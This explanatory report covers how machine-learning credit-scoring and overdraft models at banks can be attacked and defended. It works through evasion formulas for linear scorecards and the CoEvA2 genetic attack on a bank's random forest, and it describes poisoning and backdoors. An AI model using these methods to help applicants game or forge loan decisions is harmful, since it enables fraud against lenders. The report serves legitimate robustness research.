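# Cyber-attack exposure of machine-learning models in banks, and how it changes with model complexity

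## How banks score borrowers and how such models can be attacked

Credit scoring turns what a lender knows about an applicant into a number that estimates the chance of repayment. For decades lenders did this with short statistical formulas. Many now also use machine-learning models, which are fitted to records of past loans and can pick up patterns that a short formula misses. Banks run similar models on payments to catch fraud.

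Because these models decide who gets loans, some people have a reason to tamper with them. An applicant can overstate their income on the form. A competitor can submit many made-up applications and use the responses to build a copy of the model. Someone with access to the loan records can corrupt them before the bank trains its next model, and a hacker can break into the server. Whether complex models are more exposed than simple ones, as is often assumed, depends on the type of attack and on what "complex" means, and the evidence is mixed.

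### One loan application

A customer might ask a bank for €8,000 over four years to buy a used car. She or a broker fills in a web form with her monthly income (€2,400), her employer, her rent and the purpose of the loan. The bank then adds data that she does not enter herself. It gets her borrowing history from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, and if she already has an account with the bank, it can also look at her transactions.

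Software then computes features, the inputs that the model works with. At 9% interest the new loan costs about €199 a month. She already repays €350 on other debts, so her repayments would take 549/2,400, or 23%, of her income. If she had written €2,900 on the form, the figure would be 19%. Income is a mutable feature, one that an applicant can change or misreport, whereas five years of bureau history cannot be changed quickly, if at all. The features are also linked. If she asks for a smaller loan, the instalment and the repayment ratio both fall, and no valid application could change the ratio alone. Researchers call an attack that respects such links a constrained attack.

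The model turns the features into a probability of default, which banks often rescale into points so that a higher score is better. The bank compares the score with a cut-off and applies some fixed rules, such as a minimum age. Banks differ in how much they then involve a person. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025. The banks reported that AI supports human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, which some of them grant automatically (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). Some used "human in the loop" loosely, to mean only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked.

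A bank that refuses an applicant usually has to give reasons, and many countries require this by law. The reasons are typically the features that lowered the applicant's score the most. They help an honest applicant, but they are equally useful to someone who wants to know which answer on the form to change.

A year or two later the bank knows whether she repaid, and her record joins the data for the next version of the model. Refused applicants leave no such record, so the bank learns only from people it accepted, including any who lied on their applications. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. Anyone who wants to corrupt a model through its data therefore has to get bad records past the staff who review each batch, then wait for the next refit.

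### The models themselves

Banks traditionally score borrowers with a scorecard, which adds up weighted applicant characteristics. Statisticians usually fit it by logistic regression. For an applicant with features x₁, x₂, …, it computes z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and the probability of default is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An extra €100 of income shifts z by the same amount for every applicant.

A decision tree puts each borrower through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether repayments exceed 35% of income and whether the borrower missed a payment in the past year. Each path ends in a leaf, and the borrower's score is the default rate of the past borrowers who reached that leaf. A higher income therefore has no effect on the score until it moves the borrower across a threshold, at which point the score may change a lot.

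A single tree predicts rather poorly, so modellers combine many into a tree ensemble. One type, the random forest, averages trees grown on random samples of the borrowers and features. Another, gradient boosting, adds small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones; XGBoost is the best-known software for it. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer, and can represent almost any smooth relation between inputs and output.

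The newest type is the tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, a large network that its developers train in advance on synthetic tables. With each new case, the bank sends records of past borrowers with known outcomes, and the network predicts from those examples. The bank therefore does not have to train the model on its own loans, but each request contains real customer data.

The latest official breakdown of the types of model that financial firms use, among those covering many firms, is in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses. Transformers, the networks behind language models, came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees. These figures cover every use of AI, from insurance pricing to document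 search.

Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks in the ECB's small sample mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. None used generative AI to score borrowers, and the reasons they gave were development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. Most had either added the new model to an older one or run both for a period before replacing the old one.

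AI appears to be much less common in credit scoring than in banking overall. The European Banking Authority (EBA) report *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks that deploy AI at 92%, but that includes uses such as chatbots and meeting minutes. Ten of the ECB's 13 banks used AI for credit scoring. The ECB says these ten make up about 67% of the large banks that report using it for this purpose in production, which implies a total of roughly 15 out of the 110 large banks in the 2024 data. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since supervisors have not settled whether logistic regression counts as AI. For the models that set a bank's capital requirement, which supervisors must approve, Esade's *AI, credit risk management and data protection* cites EBA findings that most banks still use regression and few use tree-based models.

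The UK regulators repeated their survey in 2026 with 196 firms. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% now use AI, and generative AI makes up 56% of reported systems. Foundation models made up 17% of uses in 2024, but the respondents and questions both changed between the two surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Few firms were ready to let AI agents approve anything for a customer. Operations and IT accounts for the largest share of reported deployments, around 31%.

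### Four meanings of complexity

A model can be complex in several ways, and each affects security differently. When the Bank of England asked firms in 2024 how they judge complexity, their answers included parameter count, interpretability, code and data. In this report, a model is more complex the further it departs from a short weighted sum, whether because it has more parameters, has more interactions between features, is harder to interpret or needs more software to run.

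The number of parameters is the easiest measure of a model's complexity to count. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022), in *Machine learning in credit risk*, fitted several models to the same public loan data with 22 input variables. A logistic regression on those inputs has at most 23 parameters. Their boosted model has 40 trees with up to 32 leaves each, so at most 1,280 leaf values plus the thresholds. Their neural network, with hidden layers of 300, 200 and 100 units, has 87,301 parameters, counted the same way. A model with more parameters has more room to memorise individual borrowers, which matters for privacy, and to hide behaviour that someone planted, but it takes more work to copy. In principle, 23 well-chosen queries that return exact probabilities are enough to solve for the regression's 23 parameters.

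In a scorecard, the effect of income does not depend on the applicant's other features, so a trick that works for one applicant works for the next. In a tree ensemble, features can interact, so the same €500 change in income may do nothing for most people but flip the decision for a few whose other features put them close to a threshold. This makes the rule harder to guess and to pass on as advice. Interactions can also create unexpected points where a tiny change has a large effect, and a patient attacker can search for them.

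Opacity is how hard it is for a given person to see why a model gave its answer. It helps the bank against fraudsters but hinders the bank's own validators. Size is only part of the cause, since even a short scorecard is opaque to the bank if the vendor keeps the weights secret. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside.

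A bank can run a scorecard in a few lines of database code, but a neural network needs numerical libraries, often specialised chips, and a model file that must be stored and loaded safely. Most of the ECB's 13 banks built their models in house, but they often relied on external risk engines, data or open-source libraries, and often hosted the result in an outside cloud. Each of these components adds to the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider or insider can influence a model or learn from it. The attack surface depends on how a bank deploys a model as well as on the model's type, so a scorecard on a badly run cloud platform can be more exposed than a well-run neural network.

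### Who attacks, and how

The applicant has the most obvious motive and the least information. She knows her own file, sees one decision and perhaps some reasons, and cannot apply fifty times without drawing attention. She has black-box access, meaning that she sees only the model's answers. A broker who submits hundreds of applications a year also has only black-box access but sees far more answers, and can work out roughly where the cut-off lies and coach clients accordingly. Criminal groups can apply under stolen or invented identities, so a refusal does them little harm. They can also test fraud models by making small payments and seeing which go through.

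Employees may be able to see everything, including the weights, the feature list and the training data, which security researchers call white-box access. Suppliers have an intermediate level of access, and an attacker can get in through an honest supplier by compromising its product. In 2026, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material.

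What attackers can do depends on which stage of the process they reach. At the application form, the typical attack is evasion, which means changing the input to a trained model to get the decision the attacker wants. An evasion attack in the technical sense goes beyond lying about income, because the attacker also searches for the smallest or easiest lie that works. An attacker who cannot query the bank's model freely can build a similar one from public data, find a lie that fools it and try the same lie on the bank. This is called a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

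Attackers can use a model's answers to queries to learn about the model or its training data. In model extraction, they rebuild the model from its answers, either to save the cost of developing one or to prepare an evasion attack offline. In membership inference, they work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a credit model, that fact can itself be sensitive, for instance if the bank trained the model only on customers who had fallen into arrears.

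Attacks on the training data take longer. Data poisoning corrupts the records, such as by marking a group of bad loans as repaid, so that the next model makes the errors the attacker wants. A backdoor is a narrower attack that gives the model a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input pattern. The model performs normally on ordinary applications but approves any that contain, for example, a particular combination of loan amount and employer code. Normal accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor, because the test data do not contain the pattern.

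Finally, an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning can break into the bank's systems and change the cut-off, overwrite the score or steal the customer database. The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). In July 2026 the ECB wrote to the chief executives of all the large banks it supervises and demanded action plans by the end of October. It did so because new AI models find software flaws and write working attacks for them much faster than before, according to *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (Mondaq, 2026). This threatens every system in a bank, including the credit model, and the threat is greatest for models that need a lot of software.

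### AUC and robust accuracy

Lenders usually judge a credit model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model gives scores of 720, 660 and 610 to three borrowers who will repay, and 640 and 560 to two who will default. Pairing each good borrower with each defaulter gives six pairs. The good borrower scores higher in all of them except 610 against 640, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off of 650, the bank accepts the first two good borrowers, wrongly refuses the third, and correctly refuses both defaulters. Four of its five decisions are right, an accuracy of 80%.

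Suppose the scorecard gives one point for every €10 of monthly income, and each applicant can overstate that income by up to €200 without being caught. The €200 is the perturbation budget, the largest total change to the inputs that an attack test allows. Everyone can gain 20 points. The defaulter at 640 reaches 660 and gets the loan, while nobody else's decision changes. The bank is now right in three cases out of five, so its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy is the share of cases a model still gets right after an attacker has altered the inputs within the budget.

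The AUC is still 0.83, and it would stay there if all five added 20 points, because their order would not change. A bank that monitored only the AUC would notice nothing until the loan went bad.

Many tests of robust accuracy let the attacker push every case towards the wrong answer, which includes lowering the scores of good borrowers. The borrower at 660 then drops to 640 and is refused, and robust accuracy falls to 40%. Borrowers rarely try to lower their own scores, so for credit the 60%, which leaves out these downward attacks, is closer to the real danger. The meaning of a reported collapse under attack depends on which kind of robust accuracy the study computed, how large the attacker's budget was, and whether the altered applications were possible at all.

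### The Banco de España framework

Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, both economists at the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, supplied the question from which this report starts. They wanted to set what a lender gains from machine learning against the trouble it causes a supervisor. Working from the procedure by which supervisors validate banks' internal capital models, they drew up 13 risk factors in three groups:

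- Statistics: stability of the predictions, overfitting, the number of settings to tune, recalibration over time, and preparation of the input data.
- Technology: transparency, carbon footprint, dependence on outside providers, and cyber-attacks.
- Market conduct: privacy, auditability, interpretability and bias.

They then fitted five models to "Give Me Some Credit", a public data set of 120,000 loans, and compared each with a plain logistic regression. The simplest of the five was LASSO, a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks unhelpful coefficients to zero. They gave each model a risk score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) in each group. To weight the groups, they counted how often regulatory documents on a given use of models, such as credit scoring, mention terms from each group. The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to their published scores and credit-scoring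 weights, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

| Model | AUC gain over logistic regression | Statistics | Technology | Market conduct | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Single decision tree | 0.4% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost | about 5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 4% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 1.7% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.86 |

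The gains do not rise steadily with complexity. The neural network, the most complex of the five models, did worse than both tree ensembles and carried about twice the risk of XGBoost. Gains over logistic regression reach 20% in some of the earlier studies that the two economists reviewed, but they do not rise steadily with complexity there either. A bank that picks the most complex model may be taking on extra risk for no benefit, although one data set with 11 original borrower characteristics is weak evidence for a general ranking.

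Cyber-attacks are one of the 13 factors, but Alonso-Robisco and Carbó did not test any attacks. They base the technology score on a model's transparency and its training time in seconds. They argue that training time can stand in for the other technology factors because a model that needs more computing is more likely to need a cloud service, which brings in outside suppliers and gives attackers more openings. They add that the actual cyber risk depends on the data and the bank's circumstances. In a shorter account of an earlier version, Alonso and Carbo did rank six models on all 13 factors, using only expert judgement.

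Training time is a crude but defensible guide to a model's exposure to ordinary intrusion. It is of little use for the other attacks. An applicant who inflates her income is trying to fool the finished model, so the time the bank took to fit it makes no difference. LASSO gets the lowest possible technology risk on this measure, but a short weighted sum is also the easiest kind of model to copy and the easiest for a broker to explain to a client. Finding out whether it is also the easiest to fool would take experiments that attack several models on the same loans with the same budget.

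## A linear scorecard and borrowers who learn its rule

Simple arithmetic on a scorecard gives the smallest change to an application that turns a refusal into an approval. How people behave once they know the rule is harder to predict. Three economists measured this behavior in Kenya by paying people according to what an algorithm inferred from their phone use, with and without telling them how the algorithm worked.

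### The smallest change that gets the loan

Flip the signs in the scorecard formula so that a higher score is better, and write it as s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The bank approves anyone whose s reaches a cut-off t. A refused applicant is short by t − s, and the smallest change to her features that closes the gap is

d = (t − s) / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The smallest change that brings a refused borrower to the approval cutoff is her score shortfall divided by the length of the weight vector. She achieves this minimum by moving each feature in proportion to its weight, because the boundary between approved and refused applicants is flat and the shortest path to it is perpendicular. *DeepFool* (2015), a well-known attack on neural networks, builds on this linear formula.

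Take a toy scorecard with two features, yearly income in thousands of euros and card utilisation, which is the share of her credit card limit that the applicant is using:

score = 1.0 + 0.02 × income − 2.0 × utilisation, approve at 1.0 or more

An applicant with an income of €40,000 and utilisation of 0.6 scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which is 0.4 below the cutoff. If she reports €20,000 more income, she gains 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and gets the loan. Cutting her utilisation by 0.2 also adds 0.4.

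The weight vector has length √(0.02² + 2.0²), or about 2.0, so the smallest change is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. Nearly all of this is a drop in utilisation, with only about €2 of extra income, because the formula treats €1,000 of income as equal in size to the difference between an empty card and a full one. If utilisation is measured in percentage points, both weights have size 0.02, and the smallest change becomes €10,000 more income and 10 points less utilisation. A published "smallest perturbation" therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they scaled the features.

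The size of the change needed also depends on how one adds up changes to several features. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives formulas for the other common measures. If the attacker may move every feature by up to the same amount, each must move by the shortfall divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.4/0.04 = 10 units. If only the total of all the changes counts, the attacker needs the shortfall divided by the largest absolute weight, which is 20 units, all in one feature.

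### What each change costs the applicant

An applicant cares about money, effort and the risk of being caught, which distance does not measure. Suppose changing feature j by one unit costs her cⱼ. If the cost grows in proportion to the change, her cheapest option is to change only the feature that raises her score most per euro, and the total cost is the shortfall times the smallest cⱼ/|wⱼ|.

In the example, €1,000 of income and one percentage point of utilisation are each worth 0.02, so the borrower needs to report €20,000 more income or lower her utilisation by 20 points. Suppose she values the risk of being caught at €15 for every €1,000 she overstates, and can lower her utilisation for €5 a point by borrowing elsewhere for a month. Lying about her income would then cost her €300, and lowering her utilisation would cost €100.

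Often each further step costs more than the last. A small overstatement may pass as a rounding error, while a large one invites questions. With costs of ½cⱼΔⱼ² for a change of Δⱼ, the smallest cost-weighted distance is

(t − s) / √(w₁²/c₁ + w₂²/c₂ + …)

and each feature moves in proportion to wⱼ/cⱼ. If the cost coefficient for income is three times the one for utilisation, her cheapest plan is 15 points of utilisation and €5,000 of income.

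### A worst case that fits on one line

Every borrower who scores 0.4 below the cut-off needs the same 20 steps to reach it, so a broker has to work them out only once. Under this formula, no trivial edit can lift a borrower from far below the cut-off to above it.

A validator, the employee who checks a model before the bank relies on it, can therefore compute the worst case by hand. If applicants can shift feature j by at most εⱼ, no score can rise by more than |w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + …. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) uses the same bound with one limit for all features. Suppose the validator thinks that changes of €5,000 in income and 10 points in utilisation could go undetected. The most anyone can gain is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Only refused applicants who score 0.7 or more can get in, so the woman at 0.6 cannot. The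 bank also knows whose stated income to check, since a €5,000 lie can have decided the outcome only for approved applicants who score below 1.1.

The exact bound on how far an attacker can move a linear model's score can still be large. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that linear classifiers with very many inputs can be easy to fool because many tiny changes add up. With ten features, each with a weight of 0.2, shifting every feature by 0.1 moves the score by 0.2. With 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05, the same shift moves it by 5. A linear model with a thousand transaction features therefore can't be assumed to be as safe as a short scorecard.

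A linear scorecard can be accurate and still be easy to fool. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when two groups have similar average feature values, any linear classifier that separates them well can be fooled by small changes. Credit data are probably closer to this case than to one where the groups lie far apart, because borrowers who repay and borrowers who default look alike on many features.

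### Lying, gaming and improving

The scorecard adds 0.4 for a 20-point fall in utilisation, whatever the cause. The applicant might pay off part of her card debt for good, which probably makes her a safer borrower. Or she might pay it down just before the card company reports to the credit bureau and run it up again the next week. Unlike overstating her income, this involves no false statement, but it doesn't make her more likely to repay.

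Score developers in the United States have traditionally counted a card account on which someone is merely an authorised user as if it were the person's own. "Credit repair" companies charge a fee to add people, in name only, to a stranger's old, well-kept account. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one added account lifts 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a better credit segment. The added record is true but misleading, because the borrower's repayment behaviour stays the same. People can do this without knowing the scorecard's weights, as long as they know that authorised-user accounts count towards the score.

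*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the gaming of a decision rule as a formal game between two players. It opens with the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents fill the attic with unread books. One player, such as a bank, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects. The other player sees the rule and may alter her features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to her and rejection −1, so she alters them only if that gets her accepted for a cost below 2. The bank scores a point when its decision on the altered features matches the true label of the original ones.

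The best rule is simple when each profile has its own price, whatever the applicant started with, so that going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The bank should rank applicants by how expensive their profile is to acquire, and raise the cut-off by the amount they will pay to get in. In the toy scorecard, if every applicant can and will add 0.30, a cut-off of 1.3 admits exactly those whose honest score is at least 1.0. It would also refuse anyone with an honest score between 1.0 and 1.3 who did not inflate it.

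For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment improves, is also intractable in general unless a similar equality, P = PLS, holds. A lender can still look for a decent rule by trial, as *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) does for non-linear models on Give Me Some Credit, loan data that the Banco de España economists also used. Its experiments treat all features as equally easy to game, though borrowers cannot edit their past arrears.

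This framework leaves out borrowers who really become more creditworthy. Hardt and colleagues compare each decision with the applicant's original label, so someone who pays off her debts is treated as gaming the rule. If a feature causes repayment, letting borrowers know the rule may do good, much as a known exam syllabus leads pupils to study.

### Paying people to look rich in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the question in an experiment modelled on the phone apps that lend small sums in Kenya and set credit limits partly by how people use their phones. Financial regulation barred them from making real loans, so they paid people according to predictions of other characteristics, such as income. The figures below come from the later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

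The economists recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so that the economists could observe their normal behaviour. In others the app paid for one specific act, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. From the responses they estimated how hard each behaviour is to change. If changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½cΔ², a person who earns β for each extra act will do β/c more of it. They estimated that paying one cent per text leads to about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per outgoing call leads to only about two extra calls. People at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

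Much of the damage arises because some borrowers game the scorecard better than others, so a high score may mean a good borrower or just one who is good at gaming the scorecard. If everyone gamed it equally, the bank could correct for this by raising the cut-off.

In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The economists randomly assigned one of two linear rules, each with at most three features. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, the penalised regression described earlier, which takes behaviour as given and chooses weights to minimise the squared error (y − α − βx)². The alternative minimises (y − α − β(x + β/c))², because people will change their behaviour from x to x + β/c once the rule pays β. For income, the alternative rule cut the weight on outgoing texts from −0.395 to −0.107 cents each but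 kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

Some participants learned only what the app was designed to predict. Others saw the exact weights and had a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table shows the prediction error for both groups, pooled over eight characteristics. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it would have paid with a perfect prediction.

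| Rule | Weights kept secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The adjusted rule, fully disclosed, did 9.3% worse than the standard rule kept secret. When both rules were disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the adjusted rule also had a smaller error, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

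The stakes were small, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The researchers picked characteristics partly because the two rules differed on them, according to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, so the average gain is probably larger than for randomly chosen ones. Both rules were linear, so the experiment cannot show whether a more complex model would have lost less to disclosure.

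### Is a simple model safer?

A linear scorecard is safer for the validator, who can quantify the worst case, but its simplicity also makes it easy for borrowers to learn. In Nairobi, 38.5% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when participants knew only the target, compared with 75.4% when they knew the weights. The reasons given to a refused applicant reveal part of the rule, and a few dozen test applications may reveal the rest.

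A bank can keep the linear form and choose features that are hard to fake. Björkegren and colleagues found that complicated measures of behaviour, such as how much talk time varies, were harder to manipulate than plain averages. Dropping every easily manipulated feature is a cruder option, which lost useful information in their simulations and did worse than the adjusted rule. A bank that can't run experiments could instead ask people to guess how hard each feature is to manipulate. When the economists surveyed 171 people, the guesses correlated only weakly with the measured difficulty (0.30), but rules built on them still did much better in simulation for one of two characteristics and about the same for the other.

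Many lenders keep the rule secret and refit it from time to time, but this may fail badly. In one simulation, with settings chosen to make manipulation matter, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The refitted rule put little weight on the feature people had gamed, so they gamed the others, and the error was about 1,490. The next refit restored the original rule, and the error returned to about 4,200. After a thousand rounds the rule was still switching back and forth, although each new version fit its own training data well. The adjusted rule's error was about 7 both before and after people responded.

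With the costs measured in Nairobi, refitting did better. It came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then slowly got worse. A lender that waits a year or two to see who defaults would need four to eight years to complete four rounds.

A borrower can work out a secret lending rule within months. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate data and spent several months studying which loans an African phone lender approved. Once he knew the rule, he took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

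## A bank's overdraft model built from decision trees

When a payment would take an account below zero, the bank has to decide quickly whether to let it through. At BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg, a random forest makes the first decision, and by 2020 it had handled more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked this model in 2020 with the bank's help and reported the results in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. They knew of no earlier attack study on a working financial system, and the methods have changed since.

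### The forest and the bank's rules

The forest has 500 trees, each up to eight questions deep, which allows up to 128,000 leaves in total. The bank describes each request with 46 features, such as the amount, the current balance and the customer's history. If the forest approves a request, even a manipulated one, the payment goes through without an employee reviewing it, and the bank checks later whether the customer repaid in time. If the forest refuses, an employee reviews the case and can overrule the refusal.

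The forest had an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 80% on test data. Both figures were 0.99 on its training data, a sign that the trees had memorised much of it.

An attacker could alter 16 of the 46 features. The other 30 include totals built up over time and values only the bank can set, such as a customer's risk grade. The real features are confidential, so the researchers explain the rules with stand-ins of similar difficulty. An altered request must still be an overdraft, with an amount above the balance, and its debt ratio must match its repayments and income.

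The researchers first tried three existing attacks. One flips the tests in the trees until the forest changes its decision. The other two are transfer attacks built on a neural network that imitates the forest. The three attacks changed the forest's decision in 75%, 17% and 80% of cases, but every altered request broke at least one rule and so could not have existed. A tester who counted only changed decisions would have judged the model nearly defenceless.

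### Breeding a valid request

The researchers then wrote their own attack, a genetic algorithm called CoEvA2. It starts from a real request that the forest refused and makes 40 variants with random values for the 16 mutable features. It gives each variant a penalty, where lower is better:

penalty = 2 × (model's probability for the correct class) + 1 × (distance from the real request) + 100 × (1 / amount) + 1,000 × (average rule violation)

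The rule term measures how far a variant is from being valid. For a rule such as "three times f must be at least g", it is the amount by which 3f falls short of g. The algorithm compares variants in pairs, keeps the better one from each pair, replaces the others by mixing the features of those it kept, and randomly alters some of the results. It repeats this for 10,000 generations. Because it allows invalid variants along the way, it can pass through impossible requests to reach possible ones.

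They ran the search on 4,000 requests that the forest had correctly refused. This took about 24 days on six processor cores. They also ran it with parts of the penalty switched off. The table shows the share of starting requests for which each version succeeded.

| Aims in the penalty | Obeyed the rules | Changed the decision | Did both | Did both, for more than 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
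| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without "stay close to the real request" | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without "ask for a large amount" | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Only "obey the rules" | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

The full attack worked for 8.45% of requests, or about one in 12. The search for small sums worked for more than twice as many, so the 8.45% figure understates the exposure to modest fraud. The search in the last row optimised only for the rules, yet it never satisfied them. The researchers think the variants drift too far from the real request to become valid again when nothing keeps them close to it.

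This attacker had far better access to the model than a customer has. With 40 variants and 10,000 generations, the search can require up to 400,000 scores per starting request, and it needs the exact probability each time. An insider could run this attack, as could someone who had first built a good copy of the model. For such an attacker, 8.45% is probably a minimum, because the researchers ran the search only once per request and note that more time might find more cases.

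### Retraining and a second opinion

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it resists them. Ghamizi and colleagues added 4,000 successful forgeries to the training data with the correct label and refitted the forest. When they ran the same search on 4,000 new refused requests, it produced no valid forgery. The new forest was well protected against this search, but they did not test it against a different one or report how well it handled ordinary requests.

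They also suggested a cheap check, in which the bank keeps using the original forest to make decisions and runs the retrained one alongside it. If the original approves a request that the retrained one refuses, the request is probably a forgery. In all other cases the original decision stands. The bank has to pay to run and maintain a second model, but honest customers rarely notice the check.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), from the same university, later turned the approach into a general framework that handles linear and non-linear rules. It includes a version for models with usable gradients, such as neural networks.

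### A score that moves in steps

The applicant from the toy scorecard had an income of €40,000 and a card utilisation of 0.6. She scored 0.6 and had to cut her utilisation by 0.2 to reach the 1.0 she needed. The bank then replaces the scorecard with two small trees and adds up their outputs. Tree A gives 0.8 to anyone with a utilisation of 0.58 or less and 0.4 to everyone else. Tree B gives 0.2 to anyone who earns at least €30,000 and nothing to everyone else. She still scores 0.6, but cutting her utilisation by 0.02 now raises her score to 1.0 and gets her the loan.

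A man with the same income and a utilisation of 0.9 also scores 0.6. Paying off a third of his card debt would not change his score, because his utilisation would still be above 0.58. A woman who earns €28,000 cannot get approved by lowering her utilisation, since even an empty card takes her score only to 0.8. A broker would need a different set of changes for each client, but for clients close to a threshold a very small change would be enough.

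Averaging 500 trees makes the steps in the model's output smaller and more numerous but does not remove them. Because the trees learn from similar data, many may split near the same value, and their small steps then add up to a large one.

The score is flat between steps, so it gives no slope to the many neural-network attacks that rely on one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that on cybersecurity data, an attack called ZOO, which estimates the slope from tiny probes, barely fooled an XGBoost model, while random search, which needs no slope, fooled it easily. Retraining on attacked copies, equal in number to a quarter of the training set, lowered accuracy on clean data by only 0.001. It also made the score smoother, and the result under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. A bank that tested its trees only with slope-following attacks could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

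### Finding the smallest change

For a scorecard, one division gives the smallest change that wins approval. In an ensemble, the trees test the same features, so a change that helps in one tree can hurt in another. Suppose a third tree subtracts 0.2 from the score of anyone with a utilisation between 0.50 and 0.59, as a boosted tree might do to correct an earlier one. Cutting utilisation to 0.58 then raises the first applicant's score only to 0.8, and she has to cut it below 0.50 to be approved. A person can work this out on paper for three trees but not for 500.

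*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) finds the exact smallest change that brings an application's score to the cut-off. It uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Each test in the ensemble has a variable p, which is 1 if the altered application passes it. Tests on the same feature must be consistent, so if p₁ is for "utilisation below 0.50" and p₂ is for "utilisation below 0.58", then p₁ ≤ p₂. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the application reaches it. Exactly one leaf variable per tree must be 1, and that leaf must match the test results on the path to it. The values of the leaves reached must add up to at least the cut-off. Within these constraints, the solver minimises the distance from the original application.

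*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that the solver either returns the smallest change or proves that none exists, and that it can minimise any linear cost, so a bank could enter what each lie costs an applicant in euros. In theory, domain rules can be added as extra constraints. Ghamizi and colleagues tried this on public home-equity loan data, with half as many features as the overdraft model and only simple rules, and had no valid result after 20 hours.

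Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of yes or no for a set of variables can satisfy m conditions at once, each of the form "A or not B or C". They turn each condition into a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and −m if it fails. The trees add up to m if all the conditions hold, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any fails. An input with a positive total therefore exists exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied at once, so finding one is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

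Many real ensembles are easier for the solver than the worst case, and it could handle a boosted model of 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. On that task, boosted trees and random forests had error rates of 0.25% or less, compared with 1.5% for linear models, but they were the easiest of all the models to fool under every distance measure the researchers used. This ranking may not hold for credit models, because loan features cannot vary as freely as pixels.

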